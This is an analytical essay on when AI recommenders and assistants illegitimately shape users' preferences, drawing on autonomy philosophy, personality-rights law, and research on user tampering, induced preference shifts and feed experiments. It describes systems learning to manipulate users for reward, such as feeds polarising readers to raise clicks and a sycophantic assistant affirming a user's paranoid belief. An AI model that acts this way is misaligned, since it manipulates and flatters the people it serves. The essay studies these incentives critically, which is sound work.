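# Protecting how people form preferences when AI systems learn from them and shape them

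## The question, the terms and three test cases

Many AI systems learn what people want from how people behave. A video app records which clips a viewer finishes, and the developer of a chat assistant collects ratings of its answers. The same systems then choose what those people see and read next, which over time can change what they want and believe. Philosophers have argued for decades about when a desire counts as a person's own, and courts have long decided when one person's influence over another goes too far, but mostly without software in mind. The question here is when an AI system's influence on someone's preferences becomes illegitimate, and whether legal doctrines that protect the development of personality can supply a standard that courts, regulators and developers could use.

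A preference is what a person wants, or ranks above something else. People show their preferences through their choices, their statements and their judgments after reflection, but these often conflict. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, separates revealed preferences, which show up in what people choose, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and well informed. Li also reports two decision experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow. So the preferences that developers try to measure are unsteady even before any AI system has influenced them. A preference shift is a change in a person's preferences over time, and it is "induced" if the AI system's actions caused it.

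### How systems learn what people want, and change it

A recommender is a system that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. It typically runs in a loop. For each of many candidate videos, it predicts whether a user will click and how long she will watch. It shows her the videos with the highest predictions and records what she does, then uses those records in the next round of predictions. The developer chooses a reward, the number that training maximizes. Minutes watched is an attractive choice because every session produces plenty of data. Star ratings and "not interested" buttons reflect more considered judgments, but fewer people use them.

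Assistants are chat systems, built on a language model, that answer questions, give advice or keep people company. They learn largely from comparisons in which people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 percent. The developer then adjusts the assistant by trial and error until its answers score well. Li lists variants in which developers use another AI model's judgements in place of human ones, or skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons.

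The raters are often paid workers who will never rely on the product. But a developer can also train on the thumbs-up that users give in their own conversations, and then the assistant is influencing the same people whose approval trains it.

That overlap is the root of the problem, and recommenders have it from the start. A user's viewing log for June records tastes that her feed from January to May helped to form. The system also earns the same reward whether it finds something that suits her existing tastes or changes her tastes so that she is easier to keep engaged. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that a poorly aligned system trained on human feedback could have an incentive to manipulate its user, if manipulation brings in more reward than honest help would. How much deployed systems manipulate users in practice is a separate, empirical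 question.

### Three test cases

Any standard for illegitimate influence has to cope with at least the following situations, which are invented but ordinary.

In the feed case, a company trains a video feed on watch time. Over six months the feed moves one user from cooking videos to angry political clips. Nobody at the company chose politics for her, and nobody lied to her about what the feed was. She now says she likes the clips.

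In the assistant case, a developer has tuned an assistant on users' approval. A man begins to suspect that his family is against him, and for weeks the assistant agrees with him as the belief grows. He rates the conversations highly. The assistant is showing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this is inaccurate or against their interests.

In the campaign case, a voter talks to a chatbot for ten minutes and changes their mind about how to vote. The chatbot's facts were mostly accurate. The voter does not know who paid for the chatbot, because the sponsor did not disclose its role.

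### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion here means giving a person reasons and letting her weigh them. Coercion uses force or threats to leave her no acceptable alternative. Manipulation influences a person by bypassing her judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a fitness assistant that its developer has trained to maximise engagement. The assistant doesn't tell the user about the risks of excessive exercise and exploits his worries about his body, and he ends up injured.

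They treat two related kinds of influence separately. Deception aims to create a false belief, while exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances and need not leave the victim worse off. For example, a seller who charges a traveller dying of thirst an outrageous price for water exploits him, even though the traveller gains from buying it. Their AI example is an online casino whose software identifies likely addicts from their betting patterns and offers them a free bet whenever the cursor moves towards the exit.

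Gabriel and colleagues call secrecy a common and salient feature of manipulation, but they do not make it a necessary one. They also allow that manipulation can come from a badly specified objective, or from design meant to keep users engaged, without any developer having planned it. An investigator can look for secrecy and intent, but their absence would not rule out manipulation. This matters a good deal in the feed case, where a search for intent would probably find only an engineer who wanted to raise a metric.

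Influence that bypasses reasoning does not always wrong the person. On some German motorways, painted lines get closer together before a dangerous stretch, so that drivers feel they are speeding up and brake without thinking. Few would object to this. So besides sorting influence into kinds, Gabriel and colleagues weigh the influencer's intent, the opacity of the method, the balance of power, who gains and who loses, and what the relationship leads a person to expect. People expect a seller to push a product, but they do not expect it of a friend or a therapist, and an AI assistant can come to resemble either.

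Some choices, such as becoming a parent, change the values by which the chooser will later judge them. Gabriel and colleagues cite the view that persuading someone into or out of such a choice, even with good reasons, may intrude on her right to find out for herself who she will become.

None of the three test cases involves coercion. The campaign case looks like persuasion with one relevant fact withheld. In the assistant case, the influence exploits the man's wish for agreement, though he sought that agreement himself. The feed case is the oddest because no one directed an argument or a trick at the user. Each clip's maker had something to say, but the feed ordered the clips by predicted watch time.

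### Two tests of whether a preference is one's own

Autonomy is the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own. Philosophers propose two main ways to decide whether a preference is a person's own. One is based on her current attitude to the preference, and the other on how she acquired it.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, clearly restates the endorsement view, which he had held since the 1970s. People find desires in themselves and can step back from them. If someone accepts a desire as expressing what she really wants, she identifies with it, and its force becomes her own. If she rejects it, she may still feel it, and even act on it, but against her will. Frankfurt imagines a sudden urge to kill his beloved son. The urge is real, but it gives him no reason to act, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. A person's will is free when the desire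 that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by.

Frankfurt's test does not consider where a desire came from. Aristotle thought people were responsible for their characters because they had partly caused them. Frankfurt disagrees, and says that what counts is our present effort to manage ourselves, "not the story of how we came to be". He adds that causes "outside our control and indifferent to our interests and wishes" might happen to produce the inner harmony that he thinks free will consists in. He had blind causes in mind, but the test gives the same result if a company arranges the causes for profit. The test is also easy to pass, since acceptance "in weary resignation" is enough. The user in the feed case very likely passes, because she says that she likes her clips. The man in the assistant case easily passes, because he is wholehearted.

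Frankfurt does have a more demanding notion, that of caring about something. Someone who cares about a thing, and doesn't merely want it, wants to go on wanting it and would count it as a lapse if the desire faded. We could ask the user whether she would mind waking up tomorrow with no interest in the clips. Many people might say they wouldn't mind losing interest in much of what they watch. But Frankfurt does not make caring a condition of free will, and an angry partisan may care a great deal.

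Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also starts from identification after critical reflection, but he sees that the reflection itself could be someone else's work, so he requires identification to meet procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes a later wording, which requires that others have not influenced the person in ways that make her identification "in some way alien" to her. This test depends mostly on the word "alien", which is close to what the test was supposed to explain. Vice argues that a person could satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous.

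The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) sets out the standard objections to endorsement. "Identifying" with a desire might mean only admitting that one has it, in which case addicts identify with their addictions, or it might mean approving of it, in which case people's acknowledged faults are not their own. Endorsement also leads to a regress. If manipulation can taint a desire, it can also taint the person's approval of that desire, so the approval would itself need to be approved, and so on. This regress is a practical worry for AI systems because an assistant that talks with someone every day can affect both their opinions and how they judge those opinions.

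A fable shows why satisfaction with one's present wants may not be enough. The fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (2016), in *Sour Grapes*, a book first published in 1983, calls preferences of this kind adaptive: people adjust what they want to what they can get. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants must say that the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. Yet he dislikes them only because he was sure that he could not have them, so his dislike can hardly justify keeping them from him. The preface to Elster's 2016 edition takes this to its limit. If preferences adapt without end, then whatever we do will satisfy them, and the instruction to satisfy preferences no longer tells us to do anything in particular. Replace the utilitarian with a training process that maximises approval and the difficulty carries over almost unchanged. (The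 fox at least did it to himself.)

The history view concerns how the person came by the desire. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, argues that coherence and endorsement cannot be sufficient, because brainwashing can produce both. He notes that an entire life can be "coherently" manipulated as easily as a single set of desires. He also observes that hypnosis and subliminal messages make a person want something rather than stop her from doing what she wants, so a theory that covers only obstacles to action will miss them.

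In *History and Personal Autonomy*, Mele (1993) quotes the three conditions Christman proposed instead for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection. Third, her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman later told Mele that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present, which brings back some of what Frankfurt cared about.

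This test comes nearer to what seems wrong in the feed case. If someone had shown the user in January how her viewing would change by June, she might well have objected. But the test relies on her answer to a hypothetical question, and that answer depends on when we imagine asking her. She might resist in January, when she likes cooking, but see nothing to resist by May, when she likes the clips. The assistant case raises a further problem because the man's trouble starts with a belief, and Christman wrote mainly about preferences and left open whether his model covers beliefs. The condition about inhibited self-reflection may be the most useful part because it directs attention to features of the influence that an outsider can examine.

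### Every preference has a cause

A legitimate preference cannot be defined as an uninfluenced one, because no preference would qualify. Tastes come from parents, schools, friends, advertising and television. Christman opens by granting that no person is self-made, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* likewise grants that nobody governs herself free of influences she did not authorise. Both tests therefore have to distinguish influences that undermine a person's authority over her own actions from those that do not.

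A rule against changing people also fails. It would prohibit a music service from leading someone to love Bach. Developers couldn't comply with it anyway, because even a feed in order of posting shapes its readers by showing them more from whoever posts most. The test for autonomy can't be very strict either. Philosophers distinguish ideal autonomy, which perhaps no one reaches, from the basic autonomy that entitles ordinary adults to run their own lives. A test that most adults fail would justify other people in overruling them in the name of protecting their independence.

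### Why look to law, and why not

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) argues for using law as a guide to how AI systems should behave. Commentators have usually seen law as a way to penalise bad conduct, but Boeglin proposes that developers also use it as a stock of worked solutions to copy. A large part of the argument is that courts must decide each dispute before them, while ethicists can debate indefinitely. Courts have also refined their doctrines on real disputes over centuries. Statutes and judgments are public and numerous, and in democracies they have a better claim to bind everyone than a company's own principles do.

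Some of this support is weaker than it looks. Boeglin argues that lawyers agree on what is legal far more than people agree on what is ethical, citing the over 90 percent of district court decisions that United States appeal courts affirm. But appeal courts defer to trial judges on many points, so the high rate partly reflects deference rather than agreement. Boeglin's running example is also an easy case. Law helps an assistant booking a hotel room to work out what the customer wants, which assumes that those wants don't change during the booking.

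Boeglin concedes that law is flawed and incomplete, and clearer about what people must not do than about what they should do. It also varies by country. Boeglin sees this partly as an advantage, since a developer could tune a system to local rules, but admits that some countries' laws are discriminatory. Boeglin also borrows a distinction between conduct rules, which guide the public, and decision rules, which guide officials in judging cases. Another drawback is that much of the law on influence consists of decision rules. A judge applies them after the harm, with one claimant, one defendant and a file of evidence, and a developer has none of these before release.

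The area of law closest to this problem protects the development of personality. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations General Assembly in 1948, mentions it in three articles. Article 22 ties economic, social and cultural rights to the free development of personality, Article 26 directs education to its full development, and Article 29 says that everyone has duties to the community because only there is such development possible. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, but some constitutions, including Germany's, have made the idea a right that people can enforce in court. Article 29 implies that other people take part in forming someone's personality, which is a useful corrective to the idea that they should simply leave it alone.

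### What a usable standard must do

A standard that courts, regulators and developers could all apply would have to meet five requirements.

1. It sorts the clear cases correctly. A cookery teacher who brings a pupil to like bitter greens has done nothing wrong, and the casino that times free bets for addicts has. A standard that condemns both, or clears both, is no use however cleverly it handles the hard cases.
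2. It rests on evidence that someone can obtain, such as logs, experiments, internal documents or testimony. Christman's question about what a user would have resisted fails as it stands. A developer could turn it into an experiment, though, by showing some users where the feed tends to lead and letting them decline.
3. It does not depend on knowing anyone's "true" preferences. Neither a judge nor an engineer has access to the wants that the user in the feed case would have had without the feed, and there may be no single answer to find.
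4. It reaches private firms. Constitutional and human rights bind states in the first place, while companies run most feeds and assistants.
5. A developer can check it before release. A court usually meets one injured person after the event. A developer has to decide about a very large number of people who have not yet used the system, most of whom will never complain, and some of whom will say, like the man in the assistant case, that they are delighted with it.

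## Recommenders that gain by changing what users want

A developer judging a feed before release needs to know why it might push users' tastes in one direction. If the reward is time spent watching, and training counts next month's minutes as well as tonight's, changing what a user wants can produce a higher total reward than serving their current tastes.

### Ten sessions of calm or angry videos

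Suppose a recommender can show a user calm videos or angry ones, and its reward is the number of minutes she watches. She watches calm videos for 10 minutes every session. She watches angry videos for only 6 minutes at first, but each angry session strengthens her taste for them and adds 2 minutes to the next one, up to a limit of 16 minutes per session.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
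|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, minutes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Angry, minutes | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Calm, running total | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Angry, running total | 6 | 14 | 24 | 36 | 50 | 66 | 82 | 98 | 114 | 130 |

A system that looks one session ahead compares 10 minutes with 6 and picks calm videos. It makes the same choice every time, because a user who hasn't been watching angry videos would still watch them for only 6 minutes. A system that looks ten sessions ahead compares 100 minutes with 130 and picks angry videos from the start. Starting with one calm session would reduce the angry total to 124. The calm and angry totals are equal after five sessions, so any system that looks six or more sessions ahead picks angry videos.

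Developers often use a discount factor to set how much future rewards count in training. It is a number between 0 and 1, and training multiplies each reward by it once for every step into the future. Over these ten sessions, a factor of 0.7 favours calm and 0.8 favours angry, so this one setting can determine whether the feed leaves the user's tastes alone or changes them.

The reward never refers to her tastes, but the system gains by changing them because its choices affect what she will like later, some tastes bring in more minutes than others, and training counts those later minutes. If we score the feeds by her tastes in session one, the angry feed is worth 6 minutes a session, or 60 in all, and the calm one is worth 100 in all. The company's records show 130 minutes for the angry feed. It is hard to decide whether her earlier or later tastes should count, but training on minutes watched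 already favours whatever tastes she ends up with.

Looking only one session ahead is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Suppose she watches angry videos for three sessions, perhaps because the system was trying options at random to learn about her. A fourth session would now keep her watching for 12 minutes, so the short-sighted system picks angry videos too.

### Incentives that a training method can bring out

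Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* for changes that a system causes in its own future data. For example, a news feed's inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers, which changes who its users are, and repeated exposure may change what a given reader clicks on. Either change can make clicks easier to predict, which improves the system's accuracy without making it better at serving its original users. Krueger and colleagues don't treat all such changes as bad. A car's collision warning also changes its own future data, by preventing collisions.

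They were mostly interested in incentives that have no visible effect. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would, with enough training, learn to act on it. To tell the two apart, they built tiny tests. In one, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, playing against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. A learner trained only on the present round ought to defect every time, and simple learners did.

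The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and multiplied. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though the reward was unchanged. Even without population-based training, one standard algorithm set to ignore future rewards kept cooperating in three runs out of five. Its current move tended to match its previous one, so it attributed the benefit of the previous move to the current one.

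The researchers also tested a toy news recommender in which showing an article always raises a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see return more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that a weak prototype could pass a check that an improved version would fail. Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the results aren't evidence of how easily real tastes change. They do show that an engineer can bring out the incentive to change readers' interests by changing only the tuning method. The proposed remedy was to move each learner between copies of the environment so that it never benefits from changes it caused. This worked in the small tests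 but failed in the news simulation.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, which large platforms had begun to adopt. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a reward summed over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew a causal diagram of such a feed, in which a recommendation influences the user's opinions, and those opinions influence later clicks and the reward. Wherever that causal chain exists, the system may be able to increase its reward by changing users' opinions.

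They argue that a designer could not cut the chain, at least not easily. Their example is two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about campus politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Opinions that the system never records therefore affect its reward, and its recommendations can alter those opinions. Removing the record of past clicks would cut the chain, but then the system would have nothing to learn from.

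They call the result user tampering and define it in two ways. It is "learnable" if the chain exists and changing opinions increases the system's reward. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The second definition could be very useful to an auditor, who wouldn't have to judge which opinions are good or prove intent. The auditor would need a simulator in which the effect on preferences can be turned off, and the accuracy of the result would depend on how realistic the simulated users are.

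Their own simulation had five users, ranging from strong left to strong right. Each received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left user began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75 percent. The trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying the user. In the second quarter it showed left-leaning users mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the remaining half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now much more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. The centrist, whose tastes the system could not shift, got centrist articles.

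A simple alternative that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best got about as many clicks. A company that deployed the polarising system could therefore hardly argue that its business depended on it. Even so, repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy.

The weak point is the assumption that articles from the other side entrench people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier field experiments that changed feeds, for instance by adding content from the opposing party. These experiments found both decreases and increases in polarization. If opposing content has little effect on real readers, this strategy would gain nothing, but the incentive to look for another would remain.

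### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, ask what a developer could do about this before release. They give two reasons why a recommender gains more from some tastes than others. The platform may have more content for those tastes, and people with strong tastes engage more than people with weak ones. They propose forecasting how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, comparing the forecast with a baseline that seems safe, and penalizing the difference during training.

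The forecast begins with records of what past recommenders offered and what users picked. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method assumes that choices follow a known formula, in which a user is more likely to pick an item from a list the more she values it. A neural network reads a user's history and estimates her preferences at the next step. The formula turns that estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong. To test a new recommender, the developer lets it offer a list to a simulated user, samples her choice, adds both to her history and repeats. Many such runs give an estimate of how her preferences would change.

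The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, which makes any change suspect. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, since people change their minds all the time. Kasirzadeh and Evans make the same complaint from the user's side. If someone becomes interested in politics on her own, a feed tied to her old interests serves her poorly.

The other baseline is what Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes a user went through if she could see and digest everything on offer and fully control how her tastes developed. No one can collect data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one whose recommender picks at random. This removes the recommender's steering but not the influence of the content it picks from. If most of a platform's videos are angry, a random feed is mostly angry too, and a drift towards anger would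 count as natural.

The penalised reward is a weighted sum of the user's engagement as measured by her current, initial and natural preferences. In the ten-session example, which videos score higher depends on the weights. Adding only the initial-preference score to the current one, at full weight, gives 130 + 60 = 190 for angry videos and 100 + 100 = 200 for calm ones. At half weight, angry videos score higher, by 160 to 150. Over twenty sessions, they score higher even at full weight, by 410 to 400, because the extra minutes keep accumulating after her tastes have settled.

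Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, with 10,000 recorded sequences of ten choices each. The simulated users adapt rather like Elster's fox, drifting towards whatever preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. These are the average scores of four recommenders trained and judged with full knowledge of how the users worked:

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
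|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty got the most engagement, using items that had no value to users under their initial preferences. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Adding the penalty to the long-horizon system lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Compared with the short-sighted system, the loss is under 8 percent, which is a fairer comparison for a company that doesn't yet train its system for long-term engagement.

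A real developer would have to rely on the learned model of users. When the researchers did so, the model still ranked the systems correctly but overrated the worst of them. Judged by users' initial preferences, the unpenalised long-horizon system scored 1.28 under the learned model, but its true score was −0.08. An auditor using such a model could identify the riskier of two feeds and still understate its risk.

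The researchers acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would gain from manipulation, which is not true of every real setting. They also acknowledge that their method depends on the assumed link between preferences and choices, and that it captures only revealed preferences. A user who clicks on angry clips every night but wishes she didn't would register as someone who likes them.

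### Training that gives no credit for changed preferences

A penalty requires someone to decide how much drift is too much. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid that decision. They call part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Political beliefs are one of their examples. They train the system so that it gets no reward through its effects on the delicate part, rather than rewarding good beliefs or punishing change.

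In their example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. With ordinary training, the robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective, training computes the reward as if the person would stay put whatever the robot does. Pushing then earns nothing, so the robot takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path.

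For a feed, the developer computes future reward using the tastes the user would have had under some default, rather than the tastes the recommendations would give her. Farquhar and colleagues offer three defaults: simulate her tastes under a trusted policy such as random recommendation, apply a simple rule for how tastes usually develop, or hold her tastes fixed. With tastes fixed at the first session, the angry videos in the example earn 60 minutes against 100 for the calm ones, so the system picks calm videos however far ahead it looks, and the developer has no weight to tune.

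They tried all three on Krueger's toy news recommender, with 100 runs. Readers' interests drifted less than under ordinary training, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Interests still drifted because readers in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see, so even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. An accurate recommender shows readers the same topics more often, which changes their interests faster, whether or not the recommender gains by it.

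Removing a recommender's incentive to change users' tastes is therefore enough only if those tastes are stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but admit that stability is hard to prove. Stability could fail, they note, if the content that most interests someone with a given outlook also radicalises her, because a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still recommend it. Removing the incentive is also difficult in practice. Beyond a single step, no experiment on users can isolate the part of the reward that does not come through changes in their preferences, so developers have to estimate it with simulations and further assumptions.

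In the feed case, this method would address the complaint that the company profited by steering the user from cooking to politics, but not the complaint that the feed steered her at all. If three sessions of angry clips have already changed her tastes, a system that takes those tastes as given will keep showing her angry clips, much as the robot uses the path once the person is in the river.

### Feeds that treat tastes as fixed

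Many recommenders don't plan ahead. They estimate a user's tastes as though these were constant and recommend what fits them. A later paper, *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024), drops that assumption and recommends writing the user and the system as two linked equations, each taking the other's output as its input. In the paper's simplest example, a viewer's attention span halves at each step and then grows by the quality of the video she has just seen, and her watch time is attention multiplied by quality. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality falls to one half, attention settles at 1 and watch time at one half, a quarter of its earlier level. A designer who took her attention as fixed would have predicted that watch time would only halve.

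*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a standard algorithm of this sort when users' tastes move towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what its users like, despite its false assumption. The outcome depends heavily on how it divides its recommendations between exploring (trying things to learn about the user) and exploiting (recommending what it already estimates the user likes). Algorithms that exploit more can push users' tastes towards extremes. The paper also describes earlier models with related results. In one, by Rossi and colleagues, less randomness made recommendations more effective and opinions more polarised. In another, by Kalimeris and colleagues, engagement rose as the range of users' tastes narrowed.

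So a feed can change people substantially without any incentive to do so, and a regulator who looked only for long-horizon training would miss it. But each of these results rests on a guess about how people respond to content, and the guesses differ. In Krueger's model, readers come to like whatever they see. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, partisans react against the other side. In Dean and Morgenstern's, users warm to content that fits their views and reject the rest. Mathematics can't settle which of these describes actual people.

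### Experiments on real feeds

The best-known attempt to test whether feed algorithms change users' political attitudes took place during the 2020 election in the United States. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent academics on a set of experiments, four of which appeared in 2023. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), they moved a random sample of consenting users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. But the researchers detected no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.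 They also found no effect on polarization in a companion experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources.

This does not rule out that feeds change people's minds. Everyone in the feed experiment had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand. If that feed had already changed them, taking it away for three months would not necessarily change them back.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching between feeds in both directions in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X users could choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to one of the two for about seven weeks that summer, regardless of which they had used before, and paid them to stay on it.

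Switching the algorithm on changed people's political views more than switching it off did. Among the 1,206 people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more and moved to the right on policy and current events. On an index of all these questions, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed, roughly the distance from the middle of the sample to the 55th percentile. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among the 3,759 who had started on the algorithm, switching it off moved the index by less than 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. This group was larger, so the null result is unlikely to be due to a shortage of participants.

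The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. It showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, and they still follow those accounts if they later turn the algorithm off. Posts from these accounts also appeared in their chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative activists was 28 percent higher than among people who had never switched. This would also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram.

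The experiment can't rule out another explanation for the asymmetry. People had picked their original feed themselves, and those who sought out a chronological one may differ in personality from those who accepted the default. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits could contribute. The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, and it was observed on only one platform during one summer.

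Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party. But those feelings can change when an experiment targets the content most likely to affect them. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign and had them install a browser extension. A language model scored each political post in their feeds for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days of observation, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, for one week. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

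On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw less of this material felt 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare this with about three years of the long-run change in American partisan feeling. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be as low as 0.15. Anger and sadness changed by about 4 or 5 points on a similar scale while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. About three quarters of all participants, including those whose feeds were unchanged, noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

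Showing people more or less hostile content didn't measurably change how long they spent on X or how often they reposted and liked, which doesn't fit well with the ten-session example. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. If that holds in general, a feed trained on engagement gains by making its users more political but gains little more by making them hateful. A week may be too short to tell, since the angry videos in the example don't pull ahead until the sixth session.

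### What nobody has measured

Together, the experiments show that an ordinary commercial feed can shift opinions on current issues slightly within weeks, and that switching the feed off may not reverse the shift. They provide much less evidence about preferences. Some of what Gauthier and colleagues recorded counts, because ranking inflation above health care as a priority is a preference and following an account is a lasting choice. But views on an investigation or a foreign president are closer to beliefs and judgements, and warmth towards a party is a feeling.

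None of these studies tested whether people's desire for a kind of content had changed. To test that, researchers would have to take people off their different feeds, offer everyone the same varied selection and see what each person picks. Participants also weren't asked whether they endorsed how they had changed, or would have agreed to it beforehand, so we can't tell from the results whether users would pass Frankfurt's test or Christman's. These unanswered questions are most of what we would want to know about the woman in the feed case, who now says she likes her clips.

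The experiments also don't show why a feed changes people. X's algorithm may have learned to change users because changed users are worth more, or it may have served popular posts that changed them as a side effect. A direct test would randomly assign users to recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they are trained to optimize, then compare what the groups choose from the same selection some months later. X or Meta could run this test. Outside researchers can use a browser extension to reorder what a recommender has picked, but they can't retrain it.

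## Which preferences an AI system should serve when they change

X or Meta could use a good experiment to measure how much a feed changes its users, but the result wouldn't settle whether the feed should then serve their old tastes or their new ones. AI assistants raise the same problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her some fast food. The assistant has to choose between her earlier preference and her current one.

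Suppose also that the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, soothing her health worries brought more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore supports her bad habits, and she ends up content in a condition that might have horrified her at the start. Carroll, who also led the work on penalising preference shifts, asked with other researchers whose judgement should count in such cases.

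### A model in which the person changes

Developers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward version has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
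- Θ is the set of states the person's mind can be in. Each one, θ, includes whatever affects her judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

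So an action can change the person as well as the world, and she can score the same step differently at different times. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best under a given θ if it has the highest expected total of R(s, a, s′; θ) over all the steps. If one policy is best under every θ she could reach, nobody has to choose which of her possible preferences to serve. Otherwise the situation is "normatively ambiguous".

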